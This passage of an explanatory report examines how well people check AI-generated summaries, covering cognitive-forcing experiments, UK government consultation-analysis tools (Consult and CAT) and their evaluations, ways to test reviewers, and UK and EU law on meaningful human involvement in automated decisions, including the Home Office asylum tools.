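Shi and colleagues had less success across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and form of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, dividing the work was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying on the better of the two alone. A confidence score is useful only if it is lower for wrong claims than for right ones, and a council would have to check whether this is true of its own tool. Scores for the claims in a summary also do not show which claims it leaves out.

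### Reading or deciding first

The officer can read the source or write down a provisional view before opening the summary. This change in the order of work needs no second AI. Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing, because they interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 people. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others could see it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

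The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing measures recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, without lowering their overall accuracy. But they still did much worse than people who had never seen the wrong suggestion. The three measures did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a 30-second wait.

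Participants in *To Trust or to Think* found the forcing measures more complex on average, but their preference ratings were not significantly lower. The abstract nevertheless emphasises that people liked the most effective designs least. On scores for the whole task, including the choice of replacement, people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the measures. Requiring every officer to decide first may therefore help some more than others.

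Experiments on anchoring also support seeing the evidence first. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a figure after reading background information and seeing a number that could sway them. Their estimates moved on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value when they saw the number first, and 68% when they read the information first. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the reported effect size is smaller than the paper's own averages imply.

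A summary is more complicated than a number or a picture of a meal, and none of these experiments had people read a document before seeing an AI summary of it. The evidence for reading first is therefore indirect, while doing so takes about an hour for the housing file.

A cheaper measure is to ask the officer a question before they can approve the summary. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan before drafting. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

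Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so an organisation that surveyed its staff to choose between prompts could pick the wrong one.

For the housing summary, the question could be "What does this page assume about when the landlord first knew of the damp?" To answer it, the officer has to notice that the summary relies on the landlord's statement about April. A general reminder to "check carefully" would not direct the officer to that statement.

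To keep the aids from swaying their view, the officer can also start by spending about 15 minutes reading the tenant's ten pages and noting the dates. They then open the summary and spend five minutes checking its ten claims through the links, and another five on ten flagged omissions. They read any AI criticism last, when they have their own notes to compare it with.

The whole check would take about 25 minutes. Its main weakness is that the officer would read only the parts of the landlord's 30 pages that a link or flag pointed to. If one of the landlord's April letters mentioned "the gutter you wrote about in the winter", the officer might never see it.

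## Testing whether the check works: AI analysis of public consultations

Even if a council gives its officers source links, a list of likely omissions and time to read the tenant's pages first, it won't know how many faults they catch unless it tests the officers as well as the tool. Some of the most detailed published tests of this kind come from British government consultations, where language models sort thousands of written answers into themes and officials check the results.

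### How Consult and CAT sort responses

Several government departments have piloted Consult, and the Department for Transport has its own Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). Both tools list the themes for each question, then match each response to themes on that list. In the bus-lane consultation, the list might include "loss of parking", "harm to shops" and "faster buses". If a shopkeeper writes that customers won't be able to park and trade will suffer, the tool should match the response to the first two. The summary is largely a count of these matches, with a few quotations.

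Consult generates a long list of themes from all the responses and condenses it. Policy officials then merge, split, reword or add themes until they sign off the list, and a language model assigns themes from it to each response. In the trials, reviewers saw each response beside the list, with the themes the tool had assigned already ticked, and changed any ticks they disagreed with.

CAT runs a language model over the same responses several times, shuffling them each time, and merges the themes it finds into a list. It also looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. Officials read a random sample of responses and correct the list. Several model runs then vote on whether each response mentions each theme, and checking these assignments is optional.

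If the tool ticks a theme that a response doesn't mention, it adds an unsupported claim about what the person wrote, and if it fails to tick one that the response does mention, it leaves out part of what they said. A theme missing from the list is a larger omission, because the tool can't assign it to anyone's response.

### Consult's Scottish trial

Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which received over 2,000 responses to six questions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six officials divided the responses between them and reviewed every one. The evaluation treated the officials' final choices as correct and calculated F1 separately for each response. For example, if the tool assigns only the theme "loss of parking" and the reviewer keeps it and adds "harm to shops", precision is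 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 across all responses was 0.76.

Reviewers left 60% of responses unchanged, and the median review took 23 seconds. Responses reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words. Someone who reads four words a second would need 12 seconds to read a response of that length, leaving about 11 seconds of the median review to consider a list of 10 to 18 themes.

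These scores measure how much reviewers changed, which depends on both the tool and the reviewers. If every official had clicked "save" without reading anything, the tool would have scored a perfect 1. The Scottish reviewers clearly did more than that, adding themes 1,671 times and removing them 763 times. To add a theme, a reviewer had to notice something the tool did not tick.

Makinson and colleagues compare the result with an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for 62% of responses and scored 0.81 against each other. They conclude that Consult differs from people about as much as people differ from each other. But the earlier evaluation used a different consultation, and the Scottish reviewers started from the tool's answer. They might have matched it less often if they had started with no themes selected.

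In the trial, Consult used the label "Other", for points that none of the listed themes covered, 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed a reason that the response contained.

Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or used it for general negativity. But most of the missing themes had been in Consult's original long list and dropped out while the tool condensed the list and officials revised it over several rounds. The officials concluded that they should have changed the tool's themes less. Their revisions may therefore have caused some of the omissions that the later review found.

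Makinson and colleagues also found that the corrections had little effect on how the themes ranked. In their example question, no theme moved more than one place, but the two that swapped places were the top two. Consult counted 318 responses for one and 277 for the other, and after the review the counts were 250 and 329. The review therefore changed which view a minister would have been told was the most common.

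The UK government's May 2025 press release, *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, described the two sets of results as "nearly identical" and announced that major consultations would soon use Consult without officials reviewing every response, although officials would still examine the themes and assignments through a dashboard. But the full review had exposed most of the 793 uses of "Other".

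### When reviewers agree more with the tool than with each other

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, describes a much larger test in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In that test, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. Two people reviewed each of 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738 in the second.

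| Comparison | Same themes exactly | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewer against reviewer, first phase | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult against reviewer, second phase | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But both reviewers in the first phase worked from Consult's ticks, so the human baseline isn't independent of the tool.

People who edit the same draft can easily agree with the draft more than with each other. Suppose two reviewers each keep 73% of the tool's answers, choose independently which ones to change, and never make the same change. They would match each other on only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of responses, even if the tool's answers were poor. The real reviewers matched each other on 65%, perhaps because they tended to change the same responses or make the same corrections.

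The two rows also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. The Incubator reports all the first-phase comparisons for a separate set of answers from a campaign website. Reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other, while Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In the second phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. Clearer themes may explain some of that increase, but the score would also have risen if reviewers had made fewer changes.

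The median review in this consultation took 19 seconds. Reviewers again added more themes than they removed, and marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above". That percentage suggests the list of themes was more complete than in Scotland, although the options were not quite the same.

Consult's results for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, need similar care. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against human reviewers, compared with 0.74 between the reviewers. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

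Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult can match both groups only where they agree, which is at most 55% of responses. For the other 28% it must have matched just one group. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore at most

$$\frac{55+55+28}{2}=69\%.$$

A fair comparison is therefore, at best, 69% for Consult against 55%. Consult still leads, but by half the published margin.

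*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts spent 22 hours checking the results for more than 50,000 responses. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. At the Scottish median of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7%, in that time. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* confirms that the comparison with human reviewers used a sample.

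### Blind and non-blind tests of CAT

The Department for Transport tested CAT in both ways. In the blind test, people assigned themes without seeing the tool's choices. In the non-blind test, social researchers saw the tool's choices and changed those they disagreed with.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
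| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

All the figures are averages of scores for individual responses, so the F1 in the table is not the harmonic mean of the precision and recall above it. Blind scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across the questions, and non-blind scores from 0.91 to 0.96.

Anchoring could produce a gap like this. Suppose a resident writes "My deliveries come before ten", and the tool ticks "loss of parking". Someone starting with empty boxes might tick only "loading and deliveries". Someone who sees "loss of parking" already ticked might decide it is close enough and leave it. The wrong tick would then count as correct and raise precision, which accounts for almost all of the gap between the two tests.

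But seeing the tool's ticks can also help. A person reading their 200th response may miss a passing remark about parking, and the tick would draw their attention to it. In that case the non-blind answer is better, and the blind test counts the tool's correct tick as a mistake. This probably happened fairly often, because for eight of the blind test's 11 questions, three crowd-workers assigned the themes, and a theme counted only if at least two of them chose it. If the tool and one careful worker found a theme that the other two missed, the test counted the tool's tick as a mistake.

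The tests also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of anchoring. The blind test used questions put to paid crowd-workers and three questions from a call for ideas on transport. The non-blind test used consultation questions about booking driving tests and a survey of residents of Kharkiv. People wrote the themes for the blind test, while the tool wrote the first draft of the themes for the non-blind test, and its own themes may be easier for it to apply. The department also upgraded the models before the driving-test consultation.

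Two smaller comparisons suggest anchoring but don't prove it. On one transport question in the blind test, the chance-corrected agreement score was 0.77 between two researchers but only 0.60 between CAT and a researcher. On the Kharkiv question, where the researcher reviewed CAT's choices, the score was 0.92 between CAT and the researcher, compared with 0.75 between people. But each comparison between people covers only 50 responses, and on the crowd-workers' questions, which were also blind, CAT agreed with individual workers slightly more than they agreed with each other.

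The other comparison involves no AI. The department's researchers agreed at 0.77 when they coded the first transport question separately. For two more questions, each researcher coded one and then reviewed 10% of the other's work, and the agreement score was 0.99. The higher score could reflect anchoring on a colleague's answers, but the department doesn't state which measure it used for the 0.99. The researchers' raw agreement on the first question, with no correction for chance, was 0.97, so if the 0.99 is also raw agreement, reviewing a colleague's work barely raised it.

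An accuracy figure means little without this kind of detail about what the reviewers saw. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that Canada's innovation ministry claimed a success rate of at least 90% for AI that sorted responses about its AI strategy, but did not explain how it judged success.

### Did the tool find the right themes?

The same problem affects tests of the theme list. In CAT's blind test, the tool found about 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, a recall of 75%. Only half of the tool's themes matched one of the people's themes. The other half could be inventions, minor points that people chose to leave out, or real themes that people missed. A language model decided which themes matched, and that model had scored only 0.8 when the department tested it against human judgements.

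In live use, officials reviewed the tool's themes for 32 questions alongside a sample of responses. Recall against their final lists was 90%. It was 100% for the six driving-test questions and six questions about ports, meaning reviewers added no main themes.

The department credits improvements to the tool for the better scores on the driving-test questions. Each question had about 16 main themes on its final list, so if the tool had missed themes at the blind test's rate, reviewers should have found several to add for each one. Either the tool had become much better or reviewers had stopped looking beyond its list, and the live test can't show which. The department nevertheless states that human review brings the probability of finding all the main themes close to 100%.

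### Testing for differences between groups

A tool could score well on average and still misread responses from particular groups, such as people who write in a second language. The Department for Transport therefore tested whether age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language predicted how accurately CAT assigned themes. It used 3,612 responses from the blind test, in which about 1,200 crowd-workers had answered three questions and given these details about themselves.

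Respondents' demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in CAT's accuracy. The only statistically significant differences were under three percentage points, and CAT was slightly more accurate for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white ones. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reports that CAT was systematically less accurate for some groups.

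The finding is reassuring but limited, because people who do paid online surveys are usually comfortable with computers and written English. Only seven participants had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older, too few to analyse either group separately. The people who assigned the themes might also have misread some responses in the same way as the tool, and these shared errors would count as correct.

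The test also covered only assigning responses to themes, not creating the list of themes. Suppose wheelchair users object that the bus lane removes a dropped kerb, and the list has no theme for this. If people and the tool both assign these responses to "access", the tool gets a perfect accuracy score even though the summary doesn't mention the kerb.

The Incubator's disability test partly addresses this. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% from people who did not. Consult's F1 was also almost the same, at 0.819 and 0.815. But these reviewers had seen the tool's choices, so the test would miss any bias they accepted.

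### Making the second check optional

The Department for Transport asks officials to review CAT's themes but lets them skip checking which responses it assigned to each theme. It argues that people choose whether to respond, so exact percentages matter less than the range and content of their views, and officials' limited time is better spent on the themes. Officials also read responses when they look for quotations for the final report.

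This is a sensible priority, since one missing theme affects every person who raised it, while one wrong tick barely changes a count. Wrong ticks do matter when they all go the same way. Suppose 10% of 25,600 responses mention parking. The tool finds 93% of these but also ticks parking for 3% of the others. It reports

$$0.10\times0.93+0.90\times0.03=0.12,$$

or 12%. CAT gives a 95% confidence interval with each figure, which here would run from about 11.6% to 12.4% and exclude the true value. The interval reflects how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses, not how often the tool misreads them. More responses would make it narrower without making it more accurate.

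The tool can't direct reviewers to its doubtful assignments either. The department hoped to use the probabilities that the models gave for their own answers, but these were close to 100% every time, even for answers that reviewers thought were wrong. An official who skips the review therefore has no warning about which counts to distrust. Checking 100 random responses, as the department did for each driving-test question, would at least show whether one theme accounts for most of the wrong assignments. In the Scottish question described above, a single theme accounted for more than half of all removals.

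Both tools are likely to get less checking in use than they did in their trials. Government Digital Service's *innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and that the service plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. *Consult*, the official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the tool's output as an initial stage that analysts must follow with deeper work.

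### How many responses to read

Someone looking for missing themes has to decide how many responses to read. If a theme appears in a share *p* of responses, the chance that a random response doesn't mention it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* random responses mentions it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have at least a 95% chance of meeting the theme once, the reader needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

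For a theme in 5% of responses, this gives 58.4, so 59 responses are enough. The number needed is almost the same whether the consultation received 5,000 responses or 200,000, provided the reader picks the sample at random. The first 59 to arrive are not a suitable sample, because they may come from one organised campaign.

The figure of 59 responses applies to a single theme. If a question has 15 themes, each appearing independently in 5% of responses, someone who reads 59 responses has only about a 47% chance of seeing all of them. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read 111.

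| Share of responses with each theme | To meet one theme | To meet all of 15 themes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 54 |
| 5% | 59 | 111 |
| 1% | 299 | 566 |

The Department for Transport reached a similar answer by simulation. It generated 200,000 imaginary consultations with different numbers of themes and responses, and recorded how many themes a reviewer would see in samples of different sizes. It then fitted a statistical model to the results and used the model to build a calculator. For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each appearing in at least 5% of responses, the calculator gives a recommended sample of 120 responses.

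Officials treat this as a starting point. If they find themes that the tool missed, they keep reading until new ones stop appearing. The calculator counts a review as complete when it has found at least 95% of the themes, so a review could miss one theme out of 20 and still pass.

A reader may also miss a theme in a response they have read. If they recognise a theme only 60% of the time it appears, they will notice a theme present in 5% of responses in only 3% of them, and will need to read 99 responses instead of 59 to have the same chance of finding it. Anchoring on the tool's list could lower that 60% further.

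Samples of this size are unlikely to include rare points. If ten people out of 25,600 make the same important observation, a sample of 120 has about a 5% chance of including any of them. Officials reported spending an average of 160 minutes on every 100 responses they reviewed, so reading the 566 needed to find themes that appear in 1% of responses would take about 15 hours for each question.

### Stronger tests

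To measure anchoring directly, a department could randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give both the same 300 responses and list of themes. One group would see the tool's ticks and the other would see empty boxes, so any systematic difference between their choices would come from the ticks. Someone who doesn't know which group made which choice could settle the disagreements. The ticks were misleading reviewers if this person usually sided with the empty-box group, and helping them notice themes if this person usually sided with the other group.

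Independent double reading can also be used to estimate how many faults both readers missed. Suppose two housing officers check the same batch of summaries against the files without conferring. The first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second officer therefore found 60% of the first officer's faults. If the second officer also found 60% of all the faults, the total is 24 ÷ 0.60 = 40. Between them the officers found 36, so about four remain. This is probably too low, because a fault that one officer misses is likely to be harder for the other to spot too.

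**Planted errors** let an organisation measure what share of errors its reviewers catch without having to find all the real ones. It adds known errors to summaries it has checked thoroughly, then mixes those summaries with ordinary work. The Consult and CAT evaluations did not do this, so they show how often reviewers changed the tool's answers but not how often reviewers missed an error.

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults, the catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 200 planted faults, the margin is about 7 points. The organisation should plant omissions as well as unsupported claims and report a catch rate for each. It can then estimate how many real faults got through. If reviewers found 54 real faults at a catch rate of 60%, there were probably about 90 in total, of which about 36 got through.

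That estimate is reliable only if planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. A council could copy faults that earlier reviews had missed, such as a tenant's message left out of a summary, instead of inventing obvious mistakes. It would also need to plant faults rarely, or reviewers may become more alert than usual. Staff should know that the tests happen, and the software must remove each planted fault before anyone acts on the summary.

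**Random re-review** tests the whole process after the reviewer has approved a summary. A second person reads the source without seeing the summary or the first reviewer's notes, lists what matters for the decision, and then compares the list with the approved version. The Incubator did something similar after the benefits consultation closed, when reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to another 200 responses to each question. Consult scored 0.849, good evidence that the themes still suited the later responses. But the reviewers again judged the tool's mappings instead of starting from the responses alone.

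The sample-size formula applies here too. If the second reader finds no serious faults in 59 randomly chosen summaries, the council can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of approved summaries contain a serious fault. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 summaries with no serious faults. At an hour per housing file, 59 re-reviews would take about eight working days.

A council would have to repeat the exercise when the supplier changes the model. The Department for Transport found that even minor changes to its prompts affected the results, and it had to rework the prompts and test CAT again after each upgrade.

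## What the law counts as human involvement

A council could learn how often serious faults get past its officers by re-reviewing 59 summaries. Judges deciding whether a person was sufficiently involved in a decision look instead at whether that person had real influence over the outcome, which an officer can have even if they miss the message on page 36.

People have extra rights when an organisation uses a machine to make an important decision about them without sufficient human involvement. In the EU, the organisation generally needs a specific justification for making a decision this way, such as the person's consent. In the UK, it must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it.

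### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision.

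The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the requirement by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The leading judgment on this point is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but wouldn't reveal how it had weighted the factors behind it, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

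The court applied three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **There is a decision.** The court interpreted this broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
- **It is based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's scoring met this condition because it was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
- **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

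The score itself therefore counted as an automated decision when it played "a determining role" in whether someone got credit. The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score had counted only as a preparatory step, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, which had not made the decision, or got one from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

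### Does SCHUFA apply to a summary?

A summary that ends "The tenant's account is unreliable" resembles a credit score because it evaluates a person. Reliability is one of the personal aspects listed in the GDPR's definition of profiling. If officers almost always decided against tenants whose summaries contained that sentence, the reasoning in SCHUFA could well apply.

Most summaries don't contain a verdict. The one-page housing summary describes what the two sides claim, and the officer could still order or refuse the repair. It is harder to call such a summary a decision, or to call the tool's selection of facts an evaluation of the tenant, even if the selection is slanted.

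It would also be harder to prove that the summary played a determining role. In SCHUFA, the court could rely on how often a low score led to a refusal. A similar figure for summaries would prove little, because when a summary accurately describes a weak claim, the officer will usually refuse the claim even after reading every page.

An experiment would give better evidence. Suppose a council gives 100 officers the same housing file. Half of them, chosen at random, also get a summary that includes the message of 3 February, and the other half get a summary that omits it. If 40 officers in the first group order the repair but only 15 in the second do, the choice of summary has changed the share ordering it by 50 percentage points. If all the officers had read the file carefully, the two groups should have decided much the same way.

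The gap that concerned the court is also smaller when one organisation both runs the tool and makes the decision. An asylum applicant can ask the Home Office about both. A case is closer to SCHUFA when an outside company summarises medical records for an insurer, because the insurer may not know what the tool left out.

SCHUFA therefore probably doesn't cover a summary that gives no verdict if the officer also reads the source. The case is harder when the officer formally decides but knows only what the summary contains. A lawyer could use the judgment to argue that such a decision is automated, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

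### The UK test

UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which the CJEU decided after the UK left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has also replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026. They are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Home Office launched its interview summaries in April, so the new rules cover them.

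Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now contain the same test.

The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive information such as religion, political opinions or health. Asylum interviews contain a lot of such information. If its asylum decisions counted as automated, the Home Office would need either the applicant's explicit consent or both a law authorising the decision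 and a substantial public interest.

The Act does not list everything that makes involvement meaningful. The ICO gives its interpretation in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). It says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
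- have the authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's output, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

A person must be involved in every decision before the organisation applies it to anyone, so occasional spot checks are not enough and a later appeal doesn't count. The ICO advises organisations to record how the person was involved.

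A housing officer who reads only the summary could meet most of these criteria, because the officer has authority over the outcome and uses it before anyone receives a decision. Even the last criterion may not help the tenant. If the summary omits the February message, someone could argue that the message was not among the factors "behind the decision", so the officer did not have to consider it.

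This difficulty arises because the ICO's criteria fit a system that proposes an outcome for a person to review. A summarising tool proposes no outcome, and the officer makes the only decision. The ICO's closest example is a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. A manager reviews the data behind the flag and then issues a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. The equivalent for the housing officer would be reading the file rather than only the summary.

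The Home Office could have more trouble with the criterion on training. Open Rights Group reports that ministerial letters and replies to freedom of information requests give conflicting accounts of the training caseworkers received. An officer who doesn't know that the tool tends to omit facts has little reason to look for them.

The ICO's draft shows how the regulator is likely to apply the Act, but it is not law, and a court could disagree. Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, and the law firm Hogan Lovells reported that final guidance was due that summer. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says that a statutory code of practice will follow.

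In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO engaged with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight.

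### When is a summarising tool high-risk?

The GDPR restricts certain decisions, while the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The Act does not govern how the Home Office handles asylum claims in the UK, but it would cover an asylum authority in France or Germany that used a similar tool.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. They include helping public authorities to examine asylum applications and to assess the reliability of evidence. An interview summariser seems to belong on that list, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies to a system intended for any of these tasks:

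- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

A supplier would probably rely on the last of these, because the officer reads the summary before assessing the claim. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of preparatory work: indexing, searching, text and speech processing, and translating initial documents. Under the recitals, such work should have very little effect on the assessment that follows.

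An index entry such as "arrests: pages 12 and 31" fits that description because it directs the officer to the interview. A summary that mentions only the first arrest can leave the officer unaware of the second. However, "text processing" is broad enough to include summarising, and the wording of Article 6(3) leaves it arguable whether a preparatory tool still qualifies if it materially influences decisions.

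The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk even if its task is preparatory. A tool that rates an applicant's credibility would almost certainly lose the exemption, while one that only condenses the applicant's answers might keep it. Suppliers first assess whether the exemption applies and must document their assessment. They base it on what they intend the tool to do, so a supplier could describe a summary as an aid to orientation even if hurried officers later use it instead of the transcript.

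If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the tool supplies information for human decisions.

Awareness is a modest aim, since warnings about AI had little effect in several of the experiments described earlier. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch, or explicitly require the overseer to read the source.

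Bhavya Johari, a law lecturer at Jindal Global University in India, argues that the Act weakens oversight for asylum seekers. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify certain results separately, but allows exceptions in migration and asylum. These exceptions matter less for summaries than Johari suggests, because the two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and would never have applied to an interview summary.

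Asylum authorities also have more time to prepare. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Johari describes a provisional agreement in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as asylum. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties are postponed until 2 August 2028.

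### The barristers' opinion on the asylum tools

The most detailed legal criticism of the Home Office's tools is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion by Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, dated 22 February 2026 and published in March. Its argument does not depend on calling the Home Office's decisions automated. Allen, Masters and Jackson accept that officers do not appear to be handing their decisions to the tool, and that no issue of overlooked evidence arises if an officer uses a summary but still properly considers all the source material.

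The barristers' opinion has no legal force. Campaigners commissioned it, and the barristers worked from public information before the interview tool went live. They found no clear guidance telling officers to consider all the source material, but a minister told Parliament in April that officers must do so. It is still unclear whether officers follow that instruction.

**Overlooked evidence.** Officials must consider everything material to a claim, and the barristers argue that processing the material with a tool doesn't meet that duty. If an applicant described two arrests and the officer knew only about the one in the summary, the decision could be unlawful, whether a tool or a colleague wrote the summary. The barristers add that a decision based on an important factual error in a summary could also be unlawful.

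Public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case. In the barristers' view, the Home Office had to measure the tools' errors, test for bias, assess the effect on decisions and consider alternatives. One alternative they suggest is an index that shows the officer which paragraphs mention torture, without rewriting them.

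The Home Office had tested some of this in its pilots, so a court would have to decide whether it had done enough. The effect on decisions also matters financially, because an asylum appeal costs about £4,000, according to a report in The Times that the barristers cite. If an officer's time costs £30 an hour, the 23 minutes the tool saves are worth £11.50, so one extra appeal would cancel out the savings from about 350 cases.

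Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prevents the UK from removing people to countries where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. The authorities must therefore examine that risk independently and rigorously. The barristers think that leaving the decision to AI would breach this duty, but that using AI with human review and proper safeguards, including a robust appeals process, would not necessarily breach it.

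Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that the immigration judges who hear those appeals also have permission to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise bundles of evidence. They must not use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for their judgments. If a summary leaves out an arrest, the applicant's lawyer can point this out at the hearing, which gives the applicant more protection than when the Home Office first decides the claim.

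Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. The barristers say they "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office met this duty, because it had not published its equality assessment. This is weaker than finding a breach, since a department can carry out an assessment without publishing it.

They rely partly on *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. Rickman's gender-swapping method could give the Home Office some evidence of whether its own software is biased.

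The barristers also find that the Home Office was not following parts of the government's AI Playbook, or that there were serious concerns that it was not. One of the Playbook's principles is to have meaningful human control at the right stage. The Playbook is guidance, and the barristers think the Home Office probably has no direct legal duty to follow it as a whole, although a court may use it to judge what was reasonable. Open Rights Group's October briefing blurs this distinction by describing the opinion as finding the failure to follow the Playbook "likely to be unlawful".

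The barristers' chambers summarise the conclusion more carefully. Doughty Street Chambers' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk* describes a significant risk of unlawfulness. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* uses the stronger phrase "likely to be unlawful" for some aspects, including not telling applicants about the tools.

### What applicants are entitled to know

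The barristers argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it uses AI, explain how, and give them the summaries, partly so that applicants can correct errors.

They compare the Home Office's silence with earlier failures to disclose, including *Eisai v NICE* (2008). In that case, the Court of Appeal held that NICE, which assesses medicines for the NHS, had acted unfairly by refusing to give the drug company Eisai a fully working version of the economic model NICE relied on.

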